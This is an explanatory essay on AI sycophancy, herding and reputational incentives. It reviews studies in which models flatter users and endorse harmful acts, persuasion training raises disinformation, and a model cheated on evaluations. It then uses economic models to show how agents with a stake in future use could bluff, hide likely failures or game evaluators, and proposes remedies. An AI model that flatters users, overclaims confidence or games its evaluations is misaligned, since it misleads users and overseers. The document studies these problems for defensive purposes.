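Earlier research, including *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), mostly measured agreement with explicit claims, such as a user's statement that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) studied a broader tendency to affirm users' actions and self-image, which it calls social sycophancy.

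Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 48 percentage points more often than human advisers, who did so 39 per cent of the time. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal acts. The rates for advice and harmful acts cover only answers that took an explicit side, which the typical model did on 885 of the advice requests. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

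Social sycophancy can involve contradicting what the user believes. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong, and a model that replies that they did what was right for them. An adviser who wanted to look competent to this user would confirm the user's belief, but the model contradicts it with something more pleasant. The people who posted on the forum were unsure whether they were in the wrong, so the models had no firm belief to agree with. A wish to be liked, or training that rewarded being liked, explains such answers better than the theory that users judge ability by comparing advice with their own opinion.

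The prompts also gave the models no reason to think that their answers would affect whether they were used again. This is slight evidence that the behaviour is a habit rather than a strategy, although a strategic model might assume that any user could come back or leave.

Cheng and colleagues then studied how people respond to sycophancy. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as a writer whom the forum had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that either took their side or found them at fault. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were when the AI took the participant's side.

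| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's capability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

In a further experiment with 801 people, the replies had similar effects on participants' judgement of the conflict whether they believed a person or an AI had written them. Participants thought the sycophantic AI was more capable, as they would if they judged ability by agreement. But their trust in its integrity rose by about as much, which suggests that they formed a warmer impression of the AI in general more than they drew a specific conclusion about its competence.

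Ratings like these can reward sycophancy even if the model has no stake in them. If a developer selected between an agreeable and a critical version as in the earlier example, but based the selection on users' willingness to return, a 13 per cent advantage for the agreeable version would raise its share from 50 to 77 per cent in ten rounds.

The size of this advantage is uncertain, however. Participants reported whether they intended to return, but the researchers did not observe whether they did. In the live chats, the researchers had also instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may have disliked being condemned, and might have been as willing to return to a chatbot that offered balanced advice as to the sycophantic one.

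### How much agreement users want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared ordinary chatbot sycophancy with a stronger form. In March 2026, 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and for most decisions they then chatted for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before choosing. Some chatbots had an ordinary friendly prompt, and others were also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

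With the ordinary prompt, 62 per cent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77 per cent but did not make the chatbot more popular. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Unlike in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, there was a small chance that participants' choices would take effect.

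The two studies are compatible if users prefer approval to condemnation but don't want more approval than ordinary chatbots provide. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have adjusted their models to the level users like best. Selection for approval would then increase sycophancy only up to that level. But a model that understood its users and wanted them to return would also raise sycophancy only to that level, so the finding doesn't favour either explanation.

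Conlon and Schwardmann also measured sycophancy in 54 other models from eight companies. For every decision, they sent each model two opening messages that differed only in the user's leaning. Overall, every model gave more considerations supporting the user's leaning than opposing it, and about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Newer models were slightly more sycophantic, but the upward trend since 2024 was not statistically significant.

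The paired messages differ only in the user's stated leaning, so this is good evidence that models respond to it. The response could come from either a habit or a strategy, and some of it may be reasonable. A user who leans towards giving money away has revealed something about their values, which a helpful adviser would take into account. A leaning should matter much less on a question with a correct answer, such as how much tax someone owes.

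The slanted advice was still useful. Among people who had leaned in opposite directions, the choices of those who talked to the ordinary chatbot were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than the choices of those who had no chat. Their answers to questions with a correct solution also became more accurate. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how far apart the choices were, although 82 per cent of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive choices further apart. Participants may have discounted the chatbot's support, much as Prendergast's supervisor tries to undo a worker's shading, or the chatbot may have mentioned things they had overlooked.

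### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed update gives more direct evidence of what causes sycophancy. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score responses for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

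Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than an agreeable one, while users' ratings score the agreeable answer 0.3 higher. Training favours the agreeable answer once users' ratings make up more than 40 per cent of the total reward. If they start at 30 per cent, training still favours the honest answer after one change that adds 8 percentage points, but favours the agreeable answer after two.

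The update then passed a further round of selection, in which OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. It has since promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

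The old and new versions served the same users in the same product, and OpenAI could replace either at any time. A difference in their prospects therefore can't explain why the new version was more sycophantic, but the difference in training can. Sycophancy was also a poor strategy for staying in use, since it led OpenAI to withdraw the new version within days. The company admitted, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A model with a stake in staying in use and a good understanding of its users would have had reason to avoid that mistake.

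OpenAI made several changes at once, so this was not a controlled experiment, and the company described its explanation as an early assessment. The episode is still strong evidence that the sycophancy came from training, but it gives little indication of whether training left the new version with a simple habit or a desire for approval.

### Training for an audience's approval

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Each time, 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience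 had thought of both messages.

Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. False content means misrepresentation of the product in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
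| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across both training methods and all the measures, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. The two exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased with both methods. The simulated audience somewhat resembled a real one, since human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56 per cent of 925 choices.

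This training did not reward the models for future work, so selection for approval can produce dishonest messages even when a model has no stake in later work. However, approval and dishonesty are less closely linked than the paper's title implies. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, but the trained model won only 50.1 per cent of contests against the untrained version. The false claims therefore brought almost no extra sales in that case, and they may have been a side effect of further training. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help to settle this. The experiment also concerns persuasion more than sycophancy, because the audience members did not tell the models what they already believed.

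### Copying other models

AI models also agree with one another, possibly for reasons unrelated to reputation. Models trained on similar data can give the same answer without seeing each other's work, and a model that does see other answers may reasonably treat them as evidence. The agreement would be reputational herding only if a model copied other answers to look competent.

How far a model should defer to other models depends on how much of their training they share. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model's own evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. Seven other models with equally good evidence all give the other answer. If their mistakes are independent, the seven are 99 per cent likely to be right, and the model should switch to their answer. If the seven always make the same mistakes, their answers count as one piece of evidence against the model's own, and the two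 answers are equally likely.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied copying in large populations of AI agents. They adapted the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which people chose songs to download and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Each AI agent had an invented persona and musical tastes. It saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents worked independently. Others worked in 16 separate groups of 720, where each could see how many recommendations every song had received so far.

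Seeing the counts changed what the agents recommended. The researchers measured how far each group's distribution of recommendations departed from that of the independent agents. When the songs appeared in random order, the average departure was about nine times as large for the AI models as for the people in Music Lab. When the most recommended songs came first, it was about four times as large. The comparison is rough, since the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did in 12 of the 13 models with random order and in all 13 with ranked songs.

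Agents built on the same model ended up favouring different songs in different groups. Shared training alone would have led every group to make much the same choices as the independent agents, so the early recommendations must have influenced the later ones, as they do in an informational cascade.

But the agents had no evaluator to impress, so the experiment provides no evidence of reputational herding. More capable models also copied less. When the songs were ranked, GPT-5 departed from independent judgement about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, departed more than eight times as far. If copying were a calculated way to protect a reputation, one might expect the more capable models to copy at least as much as the weaker ones.

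In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, people heard everyone else in a group give the same wrong answer and went along with it about a third of the time. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts these experiments to language models and reports that every model tested conformed to some extent. The models readily adopted answers close to their own, but hardly ever those far from them. This is roughly what one would expect if they treated other answers as evidence, since a little evidence can settle a close decision but not overturn a firm belief.

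The number of peers made little difference in that study, and in many cases models conformed more often with five peers than with ten. The lack of an increase is unsurprising because, if peers are independent and as reliable as in the example above, five already outweigh the model's own evidence by about 30 to 1, and five more can't add much to its confidence. A decrease is harder to reconcile with reasonable updating, because five more peers giving the same answer should never make it less believable.

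Telling a model who its peers are could help show whether it weighs their answers sensibly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) presents a model with seven peers that all give the same wrong answer, first without labels and then with labels identifying them. A model that reasoned well would defer less to seven copies of itself than to seven equally reliable models with different training. If it deferred more to models like itself, it would give the most weight to the peers most likely to share its mistakes.

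A test for reputational herding would need an evaluator who judges the model's ability and decides whether to use it again. The experimenter could show the model its peers' answers, then tell it either that the evaluator will see those answers too or that the evaluator will see only the model's own. The peers' answers are equally good evidence in both cases, so a model learning from them would copy them equally often. A model that copied to share the blame would do so less often when the evaluator couldn't see that others had made the same mistake.

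## Whether to make an AI agent's future use depend on its perceived competence

Such an experiment could show whether an AI agent has a stake in its future use. Developers and users can also influence whether it has one, because they write its objective and instructions and decide how much to tell it about how they choose between agents.

### What a stake could add

One reason to make an AI agent's future use depend on its perceived competence is that contracts can't fully ensure careful work. A user can't list in advance everything that makes a repair to a billing program careful, and an AI agent has no savings from which to pay for damage. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect it to be hard to assign blame when AI agents fail. But a user can always stop using an agent. If the agent values each job at 6 and has a discount factor of 0.9, all its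 later work is worth 54 to it, so the threat of losing that work would deter any carelessness that saves it less than 54. Fama made much the same argument about managers whom shareholders don't watch. The threat is weaker if the agent can escape a bad record by returning under another name.

Users also have to choose among agents. Shahidi and colleagues predict strong demand for information about agents' performance. They expect people to rely on benchmarks and word of mouth, and to have their current agents interview and test new ones. Users will therefore reward agents that seem competent, whether or not anyone intends this as an incentive.

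However, the developer can be held responsible through contracts and liability, and can train an agent to work carefully out of habit. Giving the agent a stake in its future use adds most in situations that the training didn't cover, where an agent that cared about its next job would have to work out for itself what the user wanted. But the same agent could also work out what the user would mistake for good work.

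Vehicle emissions tests in California show that concern for reputation can make people's judgments more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. A firm that tests cars may want to exaggerate their faults to sell more of its services. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also depended on how often the firm failed cars overall. The prospect of losing customers therefore discourages firms from failing clean cars, but it also discourages them from failing dirty ones, because drivers want their cars to pass even when the public wants an accurate test.

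### The mechanic who stops replacing engines

An inspector who passes a car that should fail at least pleases the driver, but Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, constructed a case in which an expert's concern for reputation hurts both the expert and the customers, even though the expert wants what the customers want. The reputation in their case is for honesty, not ability. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, sets out the argument step by step.

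A mechanic serves a series of motorists, each of whom comes only once. Half of all cars need a new engine and the rest need a tune-up, but only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. A good mechanic has the same gains and losses as the motorist, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists can see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them. At first they think there is a 1 per cent chance that the mechanic is bad.

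If good mechanics are honest, half of their repairs are new engines, so each new engine in an unbroken run doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After seven in a row, the chance that the mechanic is bad is 56 per cent, and a motorist still gains on average by hiring the mechanic. After eight, it is 72 per cent, and motorists never hire the mechanic again.

Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car needs a new engine too. Replacing it is worth 1 to the mechanic but ends the business. A useless tune-up is worth -2 but proves that the mechanic isn't bad, so motorists will keep coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later jobs are worth 9, which makes the tune-up worth 7 in total. The mechanic will therefore do the tune-up, as would any good mechanic with a discount factor above 0.75.

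The eighth motorist can foresee this. A good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either way, the repair is wrong half the time and the motorist loses 0.5 on average, so the motorist stays away. Seven engine replacements in a row then end the business, which gives a mechanic who has replaced six the same reason to avoid replacing a seventh. The reasoning continues back to the first motorist, who refuses to hire a mechanic even though the mechanic is 99 per cent likely to be good.

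This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, motorists may sometimes hire the mechanic, but the good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. A coding agent in a similar position might patch an old module that needed a rewrite, because users associate rewrites with agents that run up the bill.

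Wolitzky describes a related result by Morris about an adviser who cares mainly about keeping the listener's trust. Even an unbiased adviser avoids a recommendation that would look biased, so the advice carries no information. An agent that users suspected of favouring its developer's products might never recommend them, even when they were the best choice.

### When the mechanic's problem disappears

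Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify the conditions behind this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and every action that would make the expert worth hiring must carry some risk of looking like the work of a bad expert. Telling motorists how earlier repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate.

Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can be avoided if everyone cares about the long run. A company with a fleet of cars, for example, might accept one useless tune-up because it would then know that the mechanic was good. An AI agent that works for the same user for years may therefore be less prone to this distortion than one that serves a different user each time.

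Ely and colleagues also consider mechanics who always make the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation. In the example, motorists will hire a mechanic if they think the chance of getting one of this type is above one-third, even if they expect every other mechanic to behave badly. A developer could avoid the problem by training an agent to be honest regardless of its reputation and convincing users that it had done so. When users can't check the work, an agent that is reliably honest may serve them better than one with good intentions and a stake in looking honest.

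Reputation may also fail to discipline the agents that most need it. In a model by Levine (2021), a firm with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps its bad reputation. This is the only equilibrium for an intermediate range of patience, but it can't happen if the firm is patient enough.

### Choosing an agent without giving it a stake

A user can choose an AI agent the way an office manager chooses a printer, by comparing test results. The agent has no stake in the choice if nothing in its objective, training or instructions leads it to consider its future use. The user keeps most of the benefit of choosing the best agent, since they can still drop one that performs badly.

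Selection pressure also remains. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest test score. Each score is the sum of the version's ability and its knack for the test, such as a habit of writing answers that graders like. Ability and knack are independent, each with a variance of 1. The best of the 20 will score about 2.6 points above average, with half of that advantage coming from ability and half from the knack, even though no version was trying to impress anyone. Shahidi and colleagues say that people are right to worry about developers gaming benchmarks, and this example shows that a benchmark can mislead even when nobody games it.

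The developer can reduce this problem by changing the test, because a knack for one test may not help on another. Changing the test works less well if the agent has a stake in its future use, since it could look for ways to impress the new evaluator. But such an agent should respond as soon as it learns that honesty will improve its prospects, whereas a habit persists until further training removes it.

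### Checking outcomes and withholding opinions

Verification reduces both the yes-man effect and false claims of success, but it takes time and money. When a user was 60 per cent sure where a fault lay, checking 44 per cent of reports was enough to make an adviser with a stake honest. Honest advice then raised the user's chance of opening the right module first by ten percentage points. If checks have no other benefit, this policy is worthwhile only when each one costs less than about 23 per cent of the value of opening the right module first. Users also can't check how an untried rewrite would have turned out.

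An option that is often easier is for the user to withhold their opinion until the agent has reported. In Prendergast's model, the worker shades the report only because they have learned something about the supervisor's view. A habit of agreeing also has less effect if the agent doesn't know what the user thinks.

If the user withholds a suspicion about the fault, the agent may waste time searching places that the user could have ruled out. One compromise is to give the agent the facts, such as when the billing errors began, but not the suspicion. Another is to ask for a first report, reveal the suspicion and then ask for a second. The user can compare the two reports to see how much the suspicion changed the answer. Neither method will work perfectly if the agent can guess the suspicion from how the user describes the fault.

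### Showing results rather than actions

Prat (2005) shows in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that an evaluator who already sees the results can sometimes do better by not seeing the agent's actions. Reading everything an agent did may therefore not be the safest choice, though users may think it is.

His example can be adapted to a coding agent. Half of all faults require a rewrite and half a change of settings. Half of all agents are weak and can only guess which is needed. Able agents always recognize a fault that requires a rewrite, but they too are guessing when the problem is in the settings. No agent knows whether it is able. If the user reads the log and assumes that agents follow their own evidence, the probability that an agent is able becomes:

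| | The program works | The program still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rewrote the code | 67% | 50% |
| Agent changed the settings | 50% | 0% |

Rewriting the code makes the agent look at least as able as changing the settings does, whatever the problem was. An agent that cares only about its reputation will therefore rewrite the code every time. Half of its repairs will fail, and the user will learn nothing about its ability.

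If the user sees only whether the program works, success raises the agent's reputation to 60 per cent and failure lowers it to 33 per cent. The agent then does best by following its evidence, and its success rate rises to 62.5 per cent.

Hiding the action isn't always better. If able agents could also recognize at least 75 per cent of the faults in the settings, an agent would follow its evidence even if the user read the log. The log would then help the user judge the agent's ability without making the work worse. Ignoring the log also requires commitment, because once the job is over, the user can only gain by reading it.

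Prat finds some support in a 1992 study by Lakonishok and colleagues, in which American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds. Pension fund investors discuss strategy with their managers, while mutual fund investors typically look only at yearly returns. The finding fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways.

Ignoring an AI agent's actions can also hide cheating. METR looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol obtained its results and discovered that it had cheated. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have mistaken the cheating for skill. To avoid this, a developer could have a separate reviewer read the logs and tell the evaluator only whether the agent broke a rule. The agent's legitimate choices would then have no direct effect on its reputation.

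### Choosing which measures count

An evaluator can also decide which results to consider. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, find that better information can strengthen or weaken an agent's incentives. Both effects can occur in the two-period version of Holmström's model, in which effort was 0.45.

Suppose employers also see the score from a test that the agent can't influence and that reveals as much about ability as output does. The weight they give to output falls from a half to a third, and effort falls to 0.30. Suppose instead that they see how other agents did on similar jobs, which lets them filter out half the variance due to luck. The weight they give to output then rises to two-thirds, and effort rises to 0.60.

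Some measures encourage useless effort. Suppose employers also judge the polish of the agent's written explanation. Able agents write better explanations, but any agent can add polish with effort. The extra polish has no value to the employers, and a unit of effort on polish is as burdensome to the agent as a unit on the repair. If both measures are equally noisy, employers give each a weight of a third, and the agent puts 0.30 units of effort into the repair and 0.30 into polish. If employers ignore the explanation, the agent puts 0.45 into the repair and none into polish.

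In exchange, employers learn less about ability. The remaining variance in their belief is 0.50, compared with 0.33 if they use both measures. Once the agent has written the explanation, they may also find it hard to ignore, because it contains real information.

### Scoring stated confidence

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe. One such rule penalizes a forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

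In *The Confidence Game*, an agent with a 15 per cent chance of success could claim 85 per cent to win the job and its fee of 0.1. Under this rule, the expected penalty for that claim is

0.15 × (1 − 0.85)² + 0.85 × (0 − 0.85)² = 0.62.

The expected penalty for honestly claiming 85 per cent on an easy task is only 0.13. If the user deducts half the penalty from the fee, an agent that makes this claim expects to gain 0.04. An agent that bluffs about a hard task expects to lose 0.21, so it would do better to admit the task is hard, even though it then gets no job and earns nothing. Honesty is therefore best for both kinds of task.

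The user has to apply the rule as a deduction. If the user instead paid a bonus for a good forecast on each completed job, an agent that admitted a task was hard would get neither the fee nor the bonus. With a bonus of half of (1 − penalty), the agent would earn 0.29 by bluffing on the hard task, so it would bluff.

The rule can also fail if the reward for a good score is future work. Suppose two agents both know that a job has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the one with the better forecast will get the next job. If both say 60 per cent, they tie, and each has an even chance of getting it. If one says 61 per cent, it scores better whenever the job succeeds, so its chance of getting the next job rises to 60 per cent. A user who ranks agents by their scores therefore encourages them to exaggerate, even with a proper scoring rule.

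### Credit for warning early

An agent that was honest at the start may learn halfway through a job that it is likely to fail. If the evaluator counts every unfinished job as a failure, the agent has no reason to say so. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies contracts that encourage early warnings. Under the best contract, an agent earns the most for success, less if the employer cancels the job because of its warning, and the least for a failure it didn't warn about.

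A warning needn't cost the employer anything if it doesn't change the job's outcome. A user who hears that a repair may fail can copy the invoices, let the agent finish and pay according to the result. But if the user cancels the job, nobody learns how it would have ended. A careless agent can then collect the payment for giving a warning, so the user has to offer more for success to make careful work worthwhile.

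Suppose a job earns the user $100 if it succeeds and costs the user $100 if it fails. Halfway through, the agent learns the chance of success. If the agent has been careless, that chance is drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 per cent. If it has been careful, which costs it $1, the chance is the higher of two such draws. The agent cares only about expected pay, and the user can't fine it. The table shows the cheapest payments that make the agent both careful and honest.

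| User cancels if the chance of success is below | Payment for success | Payment for a warning that leads to cancellation | Average total payment | Average loss avoided by cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | $6.00 | none | $4.00 | $0 |
| 40% | $9.26 | $3.70 | $6.37 | $7.47 |
| 50% | $12.00 | $6.00 | $8.50 | $8.33 |

Cancelling every job with less than an even chance of success avoids the largest losses, but it also requires the highest payments. It leaves the user $3.83 better off on average than never cancelling, while cancelling only jobs with less than a 40 per cent chance leaves them $5.10 better off. Levitt and Snyder likewise find that employers gain by committing to let some projects continue even though they expect to lose money on them.

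A reputation system could imitate this contract by counting a failure less heavily against an agent that warned of it early. Declining a task deserves similar treatment, since it saves the user even more time. But too much credit for declining would give the agent a reason to decline tasks it could do.

Levitt and Snyder acknowledge that they lack the systematic data to test their predictions directly, and rely on examples. They note that independent auditors report bad news readily because they aren't responsible for it, although an auditor who later discovers their own mistake has a reason to hide it. A second AI agent could similarly review the first agent's work, since it wouldn't be responsible for the bad news it reported. But it would be a poor auditor if it were a copy of the same model and cared about the reputation the copies share.

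### Guaranteed use for a fixed term

A user could promise to keep an agent for a fixed number of jobs and then replace it regardless of its record. Suppose ten motorists agree in advance to use the mechanic, who will then retire. A good mechanic then has no reason to avoid replacing engines. If there is a 1 per cent chance the mechanic is bad, each motorist gains 0.985 on average, compared with nothing when the mechanic had a reputation to protect.

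The same guarantee would be a mistake with the worker in Holmström's two-period example. If that worker's second wage didn't depend on reputation, first-period effort would fall from 0.45 to zero. Guaranteed use therefore suits an agent that already wants to do the job well, but it removes the only incentive for an agent that works just to get the next job. It also forces users to keep an agent even if it turns out to be weak.

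If the user may renew the agent at the end of the term, the agent again has a reason to manage its reputation. *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* models an expert who wants to stay in use for as long as possible, even if they can't produce anything of value. It finds that the incentive to protect this reputation can be extremely strong, and discusses what this implies for politicians' term limits. Developers could set similar limits by announcing each model's retirement date in advance, but this gives the model little protection if users can still leave before then.

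### Which remedies have evidence from AI systems

The remedies also differ in how they would affect an AI agent that has no stake and only a trained habit.

| Remedy | Distortion it reduces | Effect on a fixed habit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying outcomes | Yes-man effect, false claims | None until retraining | Theory |
| Withholding the user's opinion | Yes-man effect, sycophancy | Immediate | Theory, indirect tests on AI models |
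| Showing results, not actions | Choosing actions that look able | None until retraining | Theory, comparison of investment funds |
| Choosing which measures count | Signal jamming | Only through training or selection | Theory, OpenAI's GPT-4o update |
| Scoring confidence | Overclaiming | Only through training or selection | Theory, related tests on AI models |
| Credit for declining or warning | Hiding likely failure | Only through training or selection | Theory, human examples, related tests on AI models |
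| Guaranteed use | Distortions caused by future work | None | Theory, indirect test on one AI model |

Keeping the user's opinion from the model has the most direct support, because all 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison slanted their advice towards the user's stated leaning. Users who don't state a leaning should therefore avoid at least this slant, whether it is habitual or strategic. The comparison doesn't show how much useful guidance the model would lose without that opinion.

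OpenAI partly blamed users' ratings for its failed update, which is a reason to choose measures carefully. But the episode concerns selection pressure more than an agent's stake in its future use.

In Kalai and colleagues' tests, stating the penalty for wrong answers didn't make the models cautious enough by itself, but their scores improved when they also compared two attempts at each question. Telling an agent how it will be scored may therefore achieve little unless it also has a good way of judging its own answers. In these tests, the models' future use didn't depend on their scores.

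*The Confidence Game* gives a reason for caution about both verification and guaranteed use. The model bluffed on more than half of its hard tasks even though the user would see the result of any task they delegated. The researchers didn't vary the chance of a check, so the experiment can't show whether more checking would have helped. The model bluffed less when they made the next round more important, so a guarantee that covered only later work and left the agent competing for the present fee might make bluffing more common.
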